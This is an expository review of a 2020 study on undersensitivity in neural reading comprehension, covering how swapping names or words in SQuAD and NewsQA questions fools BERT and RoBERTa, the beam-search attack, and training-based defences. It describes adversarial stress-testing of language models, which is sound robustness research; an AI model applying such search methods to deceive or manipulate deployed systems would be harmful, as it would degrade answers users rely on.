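# Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension: the 2020 study by Welbl, Minervini, Bartolo, Stenetorp and Riedel

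## Before 2020: signs that models ignore part of the question

In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) showed that neural networks trained to answer questions about a passage often give the same answer when someone changes the question so that the passage no longer answers it. In one example, the passage said that the Spanish renamed Fort Caroline "San Mateo". When asked for the fort's new name, one model answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. When the question named Robert Oppenheimer instead of the fort, the model gave the same answer with 99% probability.

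The five authors, all at University College London, called this failure undersensitivity. Evidence of it had accumulated since 2017, mostly from experiments that added text to the passage or deleted words from the question.

### The task and its scores

A reading comprehension model receives a passage and a question, and returns a stretch of text (a span) from the passage. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built the best-known set of such questions, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*). They paid crowdworkers to read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, write up to five questions about each paragraph in their own words, and highlight the answers in the text. This produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. A typical question is "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the answer, "gravity", appears in the paragraph. In this first version, now known as SQuAD 1.1, every question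 has an answer in its paragraph.

Answers are scored by exact match (EM) and F1. EM is the share of answers identical to one of the reference answers, while F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. Both ignore punctuation and articles. If the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model returns "monsoon trough", EM is 0. Both of the model's words appear in the reference (precision 1), but they cover only two of its four words, excluding "the" (recall 0.5). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67. When a question has several references, the best score counts. The reported figure is an average over all questions, usually on a scale of 0 to 100.

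The model in the Fort Caroline example was a version of BERT, a language model from Google. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained a network to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on one task. For question answering, the network takes the question and passage as a single sequence with a special marker in front, and computes a vector Tᵢ for each word or word piece i. Fine-tuning adds only two new vectors, S for the start of an answer and E for its end. A span from position i to position j scores S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ, and the model returns the highest-scoring span.

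The model needs little extra machinery to output NoAnswer for questions that the passage does not answer. The marker at the front has its own vector, C, and the score for NoAnswer is S·C + E·C. The model returns text only if its best span beats that score by more than a threshold, which Devlin and colleagues chose to maximise F1 on a development set. NoAnswer is therefore one more candidate to be scored alongside the spans. No separate step checks whether the passage supports the highest-scoring span, and the model can return a span that matches only part of the question if nothing else in the passage scores better.

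The best BERT system, a combination of several models, reached an F1 of 93.2 on the SQuAD 1.1 test set, compared with 91.2 for people.

### Two opposite failures

Doubts about reading comprehension scores predate BERT. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) pointed out that a model can do well on average by relying on superficial cues that hold for most test questions. They also distinguished two ways a model can fail when its input changes.

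A model is oversensitive if it changes its prediction when the meaning of the input has stayed the same. The standard example comes from computer vision, where noise too faint for a person to see can change a classifier's label. Undersensitivity is the reverse, where a model keeps its prediction even though a change to the input should alter it. Jia and Liang called this "overstability" and illustrated it with two sentences, one saying that Tesla moved to Chicago in 1880 and the other that Tadakatsu moved there in 1881. A model with this weakness treats the two alike, although they state different facts in nearly the same words.

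Their main test, AddSent, leaves the question unchanged and appends a distracting sentence to the passage. To build that sentence, a program first changes the meaning of a copy of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms and swaps names and numbers for the nearest suitable word in a space of word vectors, where words with similar uses lie close together. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" The program then picks a fake answer of the same grammatical or semantic type as the true one, such as "Central Park", and uses about fifty hand-written rules to turn the altered question and fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

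Such sentences can be ungrammatical, so five crowdworkers edit each one separately, and three others discard any version that is still ungrammatical or conflicts with the correct answer. AddSent then tries every surviving version on the model under test and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. AddOneSent instead adds a surviving version at random, so it needs no access to the model.

On 1,000 SQuAD questions, AddSent lowered the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4. Even the most robust model fell from 78.5 to 46.6. Human F1 also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but Jia and Liang attribute much of that drop to the selection step, because with up to five versions of each question, at least one group of human readers is likely to make a mistake for unrelated reasons. AddOneSent allows a fairer comparison, and the gap there is still very large. People scored 89.2, while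 one of the stronger systems fell from 80.0 to 46.9.

Researchers classify this failure differently. Jia and Liang call it overstability, because the model cannot distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that only shares words with it. Welbl and colleagues, however, list distracting sentences alongside typos and paraphrases as changes that preserve meaning, which would make the result a case of oversensitivity. Both readings are defensible. Adding the distractor to the passage changes the model's answer while the correct answer stays the same, which fits oversensitivity. But the distractor contains an altered version of the question, and the model fails to detect that the meaning has changed, which fits overstability. The 2020 attack tests this second failure directly by leaving the passage alone and asking the model the altered question. This similarity may be why training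 against that attack also raised scores on AddSent.

### Questions that the passage does not answer

Every question in SQuAD 1.1 had an answer, so a model only had to find the span that looked most related to the question, and never had to check that the text supported it. This design flaw made it hard to study how models ignore part of the question, and probably made the problem worse. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, identified the flaw as one root cause of the problem and built SQuAD 2.0 to remove it.

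They kept the old questions and had crowdworkers write 53,775 new ones that the same paragraphs could not answer. Each new question had to be about something in the paragraph, so that a model could not spot unanswerable questions by their lack of shared words. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. Otherwise, if a question asked for a company and the paragraph named none, a model could tell that the question was unanswerable. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling, without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", and the Act is the plausible wrong answer. A model that outputs NoAnswer for such a question scores full marks on both EM and F1, and any other response scores zero.

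The new set was much harder. The best of three existing models reached a test F1 of 66.3, against 89.5 for people, and a program that always returned NoAnswer would have scored 48.9. About half of the wrong answers on unanswerable questions exactly matched the decoy answers that crowdworkers had planted. BERT later reached 83.1, still below the human score.

In a manual check of 100 unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0, 21% were entity swaps, in which a different name, number or date had replaced the one in the text. For example, one paragraph gives a sea-level projection from a third assessment report, and the question asks about the fourth. Another 20% relied on antonyms and 9% on negation, while 7% were actually answerable. SQuAD 2.0 therefore already contained many questions of the kind the 2020 study would generate automatically.

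Rajpurkar and colleagues also used the rules from AddSent's first step to turn answerable questions into unanswerable ones. Models trained on these rule-made questions detected them easily, with a best F1 of 89.6, compared with 67.6 for the best model on the SQuAD 2.0 development set. A reader in 2018 could reasonably have taken swapped names to be the easy case. But the rules produced each swap without reference to the model, and the models had trained on swaps from the same rules. The 2020 study instead tried many different names and kept whichever one worked against a model trained on human-written questions.

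For *NewsQA*, the other question set in the 2020 study, Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) collected 119,633 questions on 12,744 CNN articles from crowdworkers who saw only the headline and a few summary points. A second group then looked for the answers in the full text. Because the question writers hadn't seen the articles, they sometimes asked for facts that weren't there, and annotators agreed that 9.5% of the questions had no answer. These questions are closer to what a curious person would ask than the ones in SQuAD 2.0, but their quality is less certain. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that some had wrong labels and that others asked for things outside the task, such as summaries.

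### Questions cut down to a word

The most striking evidence came from deleting words. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, wanted to know which words a model's answer depends on. They defined a word's importance as the drop in the probability of the model's answer when the word is removed, and estimated it from gradients to save computation. Their procedure, input reduction, repeatedly removes the least important word and recalculates importance, as long as the answer stays exactly the same. They added a beam search, which follows several promising sequences of deletions at once, to find the shortest input that kept the answer unchanged.

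One SQuAD passage says that Tesla took $100,000 from John Jacob Astor IV to develop a lighting system and used it for experiments in Colorado Springs. The question is "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Input reduction, which removes words from a question while keeping the model's answer the same, cut it to the single word "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Such short questions were typical, as the average reduced question on SQuAD had 2.27 words. When crowdworkers saw the reduced questions instead of the originals, their F1 fell from 80.58 to 31.72.

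The intermediate steps are at least as informative as the end points. In another passage, the Panthers practise at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University, and the question is where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. The first word removed was "Broncos", the least important word in the question according to the model's gradients. Without it, no reader can tell which team the question is about, yet the model kept answering "Stanford University" with about the same confidence.

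Welbl and colleagues objected in 2020 that reduced inputs are usually unnatural, and that it is unclear how a model should behave on them. The objection is reasonable for a question reduced to "did". A model trained on SQuAD 1.1 has to return some span, and its original answer is as good a guess as any other, though a confidence of 0.91 is hard to justify. Welbl and colleagues instead swapped names and words in the question, aiming to keep it natural, and used models that could return NoAnswer. If the new question makes sense and the passage does not answer it, the correct output is NoAnswer.

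Welbl and colleagues were less fair in writing that Feng and colleagues "simply highlight" the problem, because Feng and colleagues also tried to reduce it by fine-tuning the model to spread its probability widely on reduced inputs. The average reduced question on SQuAD then grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words, and accuracy on ordinary questions rose slightly, from 77.41 to 78.03. This was only a partial remedy, since a question of about five words is still short.

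### The same weakness in other tasks

Image classifiers can also ignore most of their input. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) replaced almost all the visible content of an image, and the network's probabilities for all 1,000 categories stayed exactly the same. They attributed this to the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which does not reward a network for using every relevant feature once a few suffice to predict the label. BERT learns to choose answer spans with the same type of objective, so the explanation could plausibly apply to models that ignore part of a question.

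*Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (Niu and Bansal, 2018) reversed the meaning of users' messages to a technical-support model, for instance by changing "install" to "uninstall". The model's replies matched the original reference replies about as well as before. Niu and Bansal then trained the model with a max-margin loss, which penalises it unless the reference reply is clearly less probable after the altered message than after the original message.

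The other two studies concern natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020) proposed that deleting words should never make a model more confident, and developed a way to prove that a model follows this rule for every possible deletion. The method could prove this for only 2.8% of test samples after ordinary training, and for 18.4% after training built around the method.

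Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, used rules of logic, such as the rule that if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. They searched for sentences on which a model broke these rules most badly and penalised those violations during training. This improved accuracy on adversarial test sets by up to 79.6% in relative terms but did not always help on the standard ones. Both men also co-wrote the 2020 study, whose preprint cites this work as a related use of background knowledge to generate adversarial examples. For reading comprehension, the background knowledge is much simpler, and less reliable than a law of logic: a question about a different person or place usually needs a different answer.

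## The 2020 attack: changing the question while the answer stays

Welbl and colleagues needed altered questions that still read naturally but that the passage no longer answers. They found some among existing questions. Given a passage about the Normans and the question "What religion were the Normans?", the model answered "Catholic orthodoxy" with a probability of 0.78. It gave the same answer, with a probability of 0.84, to "IP and AM are most commonly defined by what type of proof system?", a question from theoretical computer science. But such cases were rare, and having a program write new questions from scratch risked ungrammatical text. They therefore edited the original question, one name or word at a time.

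### What counts as an attack

For a given passage and question, the perturbation space is the set of altered questions that a permitted type of replacement can produce. If x is the pair of passage and question, and T is a family of replacements Tᵢ, the space is {Tᵢ(x) | Tᵢ ∈ T}. The passage itself never changes. There are two such spaces, one for each type of replacement:

- A name swap replaces a named entity, such as a person, place, organisation or date, with another of the same type. "Who patronized the monks in Italy?" might become "Who patronized the monks in Las Vegas?"
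- A word swap replaces a word with another of the same part of speech. In the same question, "patronized" might become "betrayed".

The replacements came from the Wikipedia paragraphs in the SQuAD 2.0 training set. spaCy, a text-processing library, labelled the names by type and the words by part of speech. This gave an average of 5,126 names per type and 2,337 words per part of speech. Word swaps excluded punctuation, prepositions, determiners, question words and several other classes, because replacing them often changed little or broke the sentence. The excluded classes include past-tense verbs, so the experiments would not normally have produced the paper's own example, which changes "patronized" to "betrayed".

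Automatic labels also contain mistakes. One name swap turns "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?" into "What was Robert Oppenheimer renamed to after the Spanish attack?" A fort and a physicist are different types of entity, so spaCy must have given them the same label, perhaps by classifying "Caroline" as a person's name.

An altered question is a successful attack if the model gives its original answer with higher probability than before. Writing a for that answer, q for the original question and q′ for the altered one, the condition is

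P(a | q′) > P(a | q).

The Oppenheimer question meets it, because the probability of "San Mateo" rises from 0.98 to 0.99.

This is stricter than requiring the model to keep its answer. The probability of "San Mateo" could fall from 0.98 to 0.60, and it would still be the output if no other candidate scored higher. That would be an error, but it would not count as an attack. The reported rates therefore leave out every case where the model gave the same wrong answer with a lower probability.

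In their preprint, Welbl and colleagues also call the inequality a sufficient criterion for preserving the prediction. This is guaranteed only if the original probability was at least one half, because the new probability is then more than half and no other answer can be more likely. One published attack replaces "legitimacy" with "digimon" in "What does the EU's legitimacy rest on?", and the probability rises from 0.38 to 0.40. Another answer could still have a higher probability than 0.40, so in such cases the program also has to check that the answer is the same.

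### The search

A question with several names in it has far too many altered versions to try them all. Welbl and colleagues used a beam search, as Feng and colleagues had done for deleting words, with the same width of five. Two numbers set its budget: η is the number of replacements sampled at each step, and ρ is the maximum number of successive replacements. The search works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original question and record its answer and the answer's probability.
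2. Sample up to η replacements of the right type, and run the model on each resulting question.
3. If one of them gives the original answer a higher probability, stop and report an attack.
4. Otherwise, keep the five altered questions on which that probability is highest. Apply a further replacement to each, with a fresh sample, and continue until ρ rounds are over.

The Oppenheimer question needed only one replacement. Two rounds of word swaps can change a question more, for instance from "Who was the duke in the battle of Hastings?" to "Who was the duke in the expedition of Roger?"

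The search runs the model at most 5 × ρ × η times per question. This limit is 160 runs for the smallest budget, η = 32 and ρ = 1, and 7,680 for η = 256 and ρ = 6. The actual number is often lower because the search stops at its first success.

The attack runs the model normally on every sampled question and needs only its output probabilities. Some earlier attacks saved computation by using gradients to estimate the effect of a replacement, which requires access to the model's weights. Running every sampled question is slower but measures the effect exactly. The attack would not work on a system that returned an answer without a probability, because there would be no way to tell whether a replacement had helped.

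### How often the search succeeded

Welbl and his colleagues mainly attacked BERT Large, the larger of the two standard BERT models, fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0. Because the test set is not public, they ran the attack on the development set and held back 5% of the training data for tuning. The model scored 73.0 EM and 76.5 F1, compared with 78.3 and 81.4 for BERT Large in a pilot run on the full training set. The attacked model was therefore somewhat weaker than a standard BERT Large, which may have made it easier to attack.

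Word swaps succeeded on more than 60% of questions at the smallest budget and on up to 95% at larger ones. Name swaps succeeded on 34% at the smallest budget and on 54.7% with η = 256 and ρ = 6. Part of the difference may be because some questions contain no name to swap. These rates exclude questions for which the model predicted NoAnswer, because changing a name in an unanswerable question usually leaves it unanswerable.

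Larger samples brought diminishing returns. As η doubled from 32 to 64, 128 and 256, the rate for name swaps rose from 44.0% to 50.3%, 52.7% and 54.7%. The choice of names mattered little. The search still succeeded on 51.7% of questions with a new list of names from Wikipedia that had no overlap with the first.

For 54.7% of questions, at least one of up to 7,680 altered versions fooled BERT. Someone who typed the wrong name by accident would run into the problem less often. But the search reached 34% with a single replacement and at most 160 runs, and many questions had several successful attacks, so these failures are not flukes.

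On SQuAD 1.1, where every training question has an answer, name swaps succeeded on 70% of questions at the smallest budget, about twice the rate on SQuAD 2.0. Welbl and colleagues call the 70% hard to interpret, because a model that has never seen an unanswerable question has no defined way to respond to one. But they take the lower rate on SQuAD 2.0 as evidence that its human-written unanswerable questions help. That seems right, although those questions clearly did not solve the problem.

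For NewsQA, Welbl and colleagues used BERT Base, the smaller BERT model, and kept only questions on which most annotators agreed. Name swaps succeeded on 34.2% of questions with η = 32 and on 37.3% with η = 256. These rates are lower than on SQuAD 2.0, even though the model's F1 on NewsQA was only 54.8. One reason may be that NewsQA questions are shorter and so probably contain fewer names to swap. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) counted an average of 8.0 tokens (words and punctuation marks) per question in NewsQA and 11.8 in SQuAD 1.1.

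### Whether the altered questions are fair

An attack reveals an error only if the original answer is wrong for the new question, and neither type of swap guarantees that. To see how often this condition held, Welbl and colleagues read 100 successful attacks of each type from the largest search (η = 256, ρ = 6).

| Judgement | Name swaps | Word swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Valid: needs a different answer, or has none in the passage | 84% | 51% |
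| Syntax error | 6% | 10% |
| Incoherent meaning | 5% | 24% |
| Same correct answer as before | 5% | 15% |

A typical valid attack replaces the United States with Tuvalu in a question about when the country withdrew from the Bretton Woods Accord. Another attack changes "annual" carriage fees to "every year" carriage fees, which means the same thing, so the model was right to keep its answer. A third replaces "year" with "scorer", producing the incoherent question "What scorer did the case go before the supreme court?"

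Welbl and colleagues find it remarkable that BERT became more confident on incoherent questions too, and the result suggests that the model made little use of the replaced word. But they had objected to Feng and colleagues' experiments, arguing that nobody knows how a model should behave on unnatural text. The same objection applies here, so it makes sense to count only the valid attacks. This table is also why Welbl and colleagues used only name swaps in the rest of the study.

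Multiplying the success rate by the valid share gives a rough correction. For name swaps, 54.7% × 0.84 is about 46%. If the 51% valid share also holds for the word-swap search that reached 95%, its corrected rate is about 48%, and most of the apparent advantage of word swaps disappears.

The 46% is only an estimate. With a sample of 100, the true valid share could easily be anywhere from about 77% to 91%, which would put the corrected rate between 42% and 50%. The search also stops at its first success, so a question whose first attack was invalid may have a valid one that the program never reached, which would make 46% too low. On the other hand, some judgements were generous, at least for word swaps. One attack that the authors labelled valid replaces "temperature" with "atm" to give "Jacksonville's hottest recorded atm", which many readers would call incoherent.

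### Which questions are vulnerable

On questions where the attack succeeded, BERT had given its original answer an average probability of 72.9%, compared with 83.8% on questions where the attack failed. The attack raised the 72.9% average to 78.2%, and it would have been higher if the search had not stopped at the first success.

The success condition probably explains part of this link. An answer with a probability of 0.98 can rise by at most 0.02, while one at 0.60 can rise by up to 0.40. Even if replacing a name moved the probability up or down roughly at random, low-confidence questions would be easier to attack. The Fort Caroline case is therefore stronger evidence of undersensitivity than an average attack, because the model's original answer already had a probability close to 1.

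Vulnerable questions were also slightly longer than resistant ones, at 12.3 tokens against 11.1. The two groups had a similar mix of question types, except that "What" questions made up 56.4% of the resistant group and 42.1% of the vulnerable one. Welbl and colleagues suggest that the model can infer the type of answer from "Where" or "When" and ignore the rest of the question, but that "What" is less specific, so the model has to use the other words too.

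Sugawara and colleagues found good evidence of this shortcut by giving an older model, BiDAF, only the first few words of each question. For a SQuAD question about when hackers got into Sony Pictures' e-mail system, the word "When" was enough, because the passage contains only one date. Given only the first two words, the model reached an F1 of at least 0.5 on 22.4% of SQuAD questions.

It is less clear that the shortcut explains which questions are vulnerable. In the same experiment, NewsQA was easier to answer from the opening words, with 29.7% of its questions reaching that F1, yet name swaps succeeded less often on NewsQA than on SQuAD 2.0. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is only rough. The category "What" is also very broad, and several of the published attacks are on questions that begin "What city" or "What percentage", which specify the type of answer as clearly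 as "Where" does.

The types of name in the two groups were also similar, except that questions with countries, cities and other political places were especially vulnerable. Welbl and colleagues tentatively suggest that place names lie close together in a space of word vectors, which would make them hard to tell apart. They cite Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), who trained such vectors in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* by predicting the words near each word in a large body of text. A result from the same paper is a reason to doubt this explanation. Subtracting the vector for Spain from the one for Madrid and adding the one for France gives a point closer to Paris than to any other word. Vectors that can match countries to their capitals must differ between countries to some degree. BERT's vectors, unlike these older ones, also change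 with the surrounding sentence.

### Vulnerability and wrong answers

Welbl and colleagues argue that undersensitivity reflects poor comprehension of the question, because it correlates with wrong answers. BERT scored 56.4 EM and 69.6 F1 on the questions vulnerable to the attack, compared with 73.0 EM and 76.5 F1 on the whole evaluation set.

The two groups are not comparable. Rajpurkar and colleagues put 5,945 unanswerable questions among the 11,873 in this set, and BERT correctly predicted NoAnswer for 76.0% of them. These correctly handled questions earn full marks in the overall score but cannot be among the vulnerable questions, because the attack skips every question for which the model predicts NoAnswer.

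A better baseline would be BERT's score on all the questions it answered from the text. The paper does not report this score, but we can estimate its range from the other figures. BERT wrongly answered about 1,427 of the unanswerable questions, which score zero. On the 5,928 answerable questions, it scored 70.1 EM and 77.1 F1. A NoAnswer response to an answerable question also scores zero, so BERT must have given a text answer to at least 77.1% of the answerable questions. The baseline is therefore between 56.5 and 69.3 EM, and between 62.1 and 76.2 F1.

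The vulnerable questions' EM of 56.4 is just below the first range, so BERT was probably less often exactly right on them. The gap is at most 13 points, though, less than the 16.6 the paper reports. Their F1 of 69.6 is in the middle of the second range and may be no worse than the baseline.

The large gap between EM and F1 on the vulnerable questions suggests a more benign cause of low confidence. A model may find the right place in the passage but be unsure where the answer begins or ends. It then splits its probability between overlapping spans, so each span's probability has more room to rise when a name in the question changes.

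Low confidence could also explain the whole link between vulnerability and errors. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested how well a BERT model's highest answer probability predicts whether the answer is correct. It predicted this well on questions from SQuAD, which the model had trained on. The model is therefore wrong more often on questions where this probability is low, and those questions are also easier to attack. The 2020 study doesn't compare vulnerable and resistant questions with the same original probability, which would be necessary to separate the two effects.

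The same experiments showed that the model was overconfident on questions from other datasets. Questions with swapped names also differ from the training data, so models may be similarly overconfident on them. However, Kamath and colleagues used only questions that had an answer.

If a model becomes more certain of "San Mateo" when the question is about Robert Oppenheimer, it is not using the name as a reader would. This is evidence of poor comprehension whether or not the model tends to get such questions right in their original form.

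### A stronger model

Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) gave RoBERTa the same architecture as BERT Large but trained it for longer and on 160 gigabytes of text, about ten times as much. On the SQuAD 2.0 development set, RoBERTa scored 86.5 EM and 89.4 F1, compared with 79.0 and 81.8 for BERT Large.

Welbl and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model on SQuAD 2.0 and attacked it with name swaps at η = 256 and ρ = 6. The search succeeded on 34.5% of questions, against 54.7% for BERT. Better pretraining is the obvious explanation, but an extra classifier may also have contributed if the model had one. Liu and colleagues' own version of RoBERTa for SQuAD 2.0 uses a separate classifier to decide whether a question has an answer before the model selects a span. The 2020 paper does not state whether its RoBERTa did the same.

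BERT was vulnerable on 90.7% of the questions on which RoBERTa was vulnerable. If the two models' failures were unrelated, this figure would be close to BERT's overall rate of 54.7%. Some overlap is expected because questions with several names give the search more names to replace, whichever model is attacked. Even so, 90.7% suggests that the weakness depends more heavily on the question and passage than on the particular model.

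The successful replacements were much more specific to each model. Only 17.5% of the altered questions that had worked on RoBERTa also raised the probability of BERT's original answer. This figure excludes any cases where BERT kept its answer with a lower probability. Attacking a second model therefore usually requires a new search, but on the questions where RoBERTa failed, a new search on BERT nearly always succeeded.

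## The 2020 defences: training on altered questions

Welbl and colleagues tried to fix the failure with the same kind of question that had exposed it. They fine-tuned BERT on the usual questions and also on questions with swapped names, labelled NoAnswer. The training objective adds two losses:

L = L(Ω) + λ · L(Ω′)

Ω is the ordinary training data and Ω′ is the set of altered questions. Both losses are negative log-likelihoods, so a question's loss is high when the model gives the labelled output a low probability. The weight λ controls how much the altered questions count. Welbl and colleagues tried eight values of λ, from 0 (ordinary training) to 2, and 0.25 worked best for both defences.

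Suppose the Fort Caroline question were in the training data. The model gives "San Mateo" a probability of 0.98, so the loss is −ln 0.98, or about 0.02. For the Oppenheimer version, the label is NoAnswer, but the model gives "San Mateo" 0.99, which leaves at most 0.01 for NoAnswer. That loss is at least 4.6, or 1.15 after weighting by 0.25. Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards NoAnswer on the second question, while still rewarding "San Mateo" on the first. The questions differ only in the name, so the model has to use the name to get both right.

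### Two ways to choose the altered questions

The two defences use the same objective but differ in how they choose the altered questions in Ω′. Data augmentation swaps names at random. For example, it might change the Fort Caroline question to "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Hungarian attack?" and add it to Ω′ with the label NoAnswer, whether or not it would be a successful attack on the current model.

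Adversarial training first runs a small version of the attack, with one round of up to 32 replacements (η = 32, ρ = 1). It adds an altered question only if the model gives "San Mateo" a higher probability than it did for the original question. For example, it might reject the replacement "Hungarian" but accept "Robert Oppenheimer". If none of the replacements works, the program takes a different question from the training data. The search always uses the current model, so it leaves out replacements that have stopped working during training.

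Both defences greatly reduced the undersensitivity error rate. The table gives results for the largest search (η = 256), with F1 for answerable questions and for the whole set, and accuracy for unanswerable ones.

| Model and training | Error rate (%) | Answerable F1 | Unanswerable accuracy | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, BERT Large | 54.7 | 77.1 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| with data augmentation | 18.9 | 72.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
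| with adversarial training | 28.3 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 |
| NewsQA, BERT Base | 37.3 | 53.1 | 61.6 | 54.8 |
| with data augmentation | 20.8 | 53.6 | 62.1 | 55.3 |
| with adversarial training | 29.1 | 50.4 | 67.1 | 53.9 |

The defended models still fail more often when the search is larger. On SQuAD 2.0, the error rate after augmentation was 4.5% at η = 32 and had quadrupled by η = 256, while the undefended model's rate rose by about a quarter, from 44.0% to 54.7%. Augmentation seems to have made successful swaps rarer without removing them, and a larger search would probably find more.

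A model could also have memorised the replacement names it saw in training. To test this, Welbl and colleagues attacked the defended models with their second, non-overlapping list of names. Both defences still lowered the error rate, so they do not depend on particular names. On SQuAD 2.0, the rate was 20.7% after augmentation and 23.8% after adversarial training, compared with 51.7% without a defence. On NewsQA, the rates were 17.5% and 28.5%, compared with 36.2%.

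Surprisingly, random swaps worked better than swaps chosen to fool the model. Welbl and colleagues tentatively suggest "potential adversarial overfitting" as the explanation, and their preprint specifies overfitting to the training set. If adversarial training had overfitted the model to particular names, its error rate should have risen on unseen names, but it fell from 28.3% to 23.8%. The model may still have overfitted to the training questions.

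There are at least two other possible explanations. A search this small fooled the undefended model on only 34% of questions, and presumably on fewer as training went on, so adversarial training draws on a narrower set of questions than random swapping does. The search may also select wrongly labelled questions. If a swap leaves the correct answer unchanged, the program can still record a successful attack and label the question NoAnswer. Such mislabelling would fit the loss of 2.7 F1 on answerable NewsQA questions after adversarial training, but not the loss of only 0.7 on SQuAD 2.0.

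### The cost on answerable questions

Welbl and colleagues write that the improved robustness is possible "without sacrificing performance in the overall standard metrics". This is true of the overall scores for augmentation, but on SQuAD 2.0 augmentation lowered F1 on answerable questions by 4.9 points and raised accuracy on unanswerable ones by 4.7. The two changes nearly cancel in the overall score because almost exactly half of the evaluation set is unanswerable. Welbl and colleagues report this split and conclude that the new objectives give unanswerable questions a higher priority.

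With these figures, augmentation raises overall F1 only if more than about 51% of questions are unanswerable. *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English* (Gautam, Zhang and Klakow, 2023) cites an estimate that 37% of factual questions to Google have no answer in the Wikipedia page among the top five results. At that share, the augmented model's overall F1 would be about 1.3 points below the ordinary model's. Adversarial training breaks even at about 39%, so on SQuAD 2.0 it sacrifices less performance than augmentation, though it is also the weaker defence.

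The pattern could mean that the augmented model reads no better and just outputs NoAnswer more often. Changing the threshold at which an ordinary BERT model outputs NoAnswer can have the same effect. Welbl and colleagues tuned the threshold on validation data but did not compare the models at thresholds where both output NoAnswer equally often.

A general drift towards NoAnswer can't explain the lower error rate. An attack succeeds if the model gives its original answer a higher probability on the altered question than on the original one. A model that had only become more likely to output NoAnswer would give the original answer a lower probability on both questions, and there would be little reason for the order of those two probabilities to change.

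The way the attack counts questions can't explain the reduction in vulnerability either. The attack skips questions for which the model outputs NoAnswer, so a model that gives this output more often could have its most vulnerable questions left out of the count. But even if BERT had originally answered every answerable question from the text, and augmentation had then replaced as many answers with NoAnswer as the model's scores allow, all of them on vulnerable questions, about 39% of the remaining questions would still be vulnerable. This is about twice the reported 18.9%.

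The augmented model therefore responds to the swapped names, but perhaps in a shallow way. The replacements come from lists of thousands of names, few of which will appear in any given passage, so a model could learn to output NoAnswer whenever the question contains a name that the passage lacks. This rule would work equally well on names the model had never seen. It is better than ignoring the name, but it would fail if the new name were also in the passage, a case Welbl and colleagues did not test.

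Gautam and colleagues did train on such cases. They took each replacement from the same passage, so that "How old was Beyoncé when she met LaTavia Roberson?" became "How old was Beyoncé when she met Kelly Rowland?" Adding 47,624 of these questions to SQuAD 2.0 raised the F1 of BERT Large from 81.2 to 83.6, averaged over three runs. RoBERTa Large did not improve (88.8 before, 88.6 after).

Performance on answerable questions fell here too, as it did with all three of the other automatic methods that Gautam and colleagues compared. They suspect that the causes are overfitting to unanswerable questions and wrong labels, and they estimate that about 20% of their altered questions still have an answer. For example, one passage says that Grieg, Rimsky-Korsakov and Dvořák all drew on the traditional music of their homelands. Replacing Dvořák with Rimsky-Korsakov in a question about Grieg and Dvořák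 doesn't change the answer, so the label NoAnswer trains the model to refuse a question it should answer. Using fewer altered questions helped. With 5,000, the model became much better on unanswerable questions and only slightly worse on answerable ones.

If wrong labels were the main problem, choosing the label case by case should help. Fu, Godbole and Jia (2023), in *SCENE*, do this by having the model label the altered questions. One network rewrites part of the question, and a second checks whether the result is a paraphrase. The program discards the question if it is a paraphrase but the model's answer has changed, or if the model's answer is unchanged and wrong. Otherwise the model's output becomes the label.

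They started from SQuAD 1.1, which has no unanswerable questions, so they first taught the model to output NoAnswer by pairing questions with similar passages that lacked the answer. Adding self-labelled questions then raised accuracy on unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions from 43.1 to 62.2. F1 on answerable ones still fell, from 85.5 to 81.4, even though the added questions were not all labelled NoAnswer.

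Self-labelling can also reinforce undersensitivity. If the model answers "San Mateo" to both the original question and the Oppenheimer version, the altered question passes the filter with "San Mateo" as its label, and the model trains on its own error. The 2020 defences use a fixed label, which is sometimes wrong but does not depend on the model being corrected.

### Tests in which every question has an answer

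A better check on whether augmentation improves reading is a test where NoAnswer is never correct. Welbl and colleagues ran two.

The first comes from Lewis and Fan (2019), who built deliberately biased training sets from SQuAD in *Generative Question Answering*. Suppose a training passage contains a single number, the 900 seats in Mercer Hall, and the question is "How many seats does Mercer Hall have?" The words "How many" are enough to find the answer, because the passage has only one number. If every training passage is like this, the model never has to use the rest of the question. At test time, the passage might also mention the 400 seats in Avon Hall, and a model that has learned only to find a number has no basis for choosing between the two.

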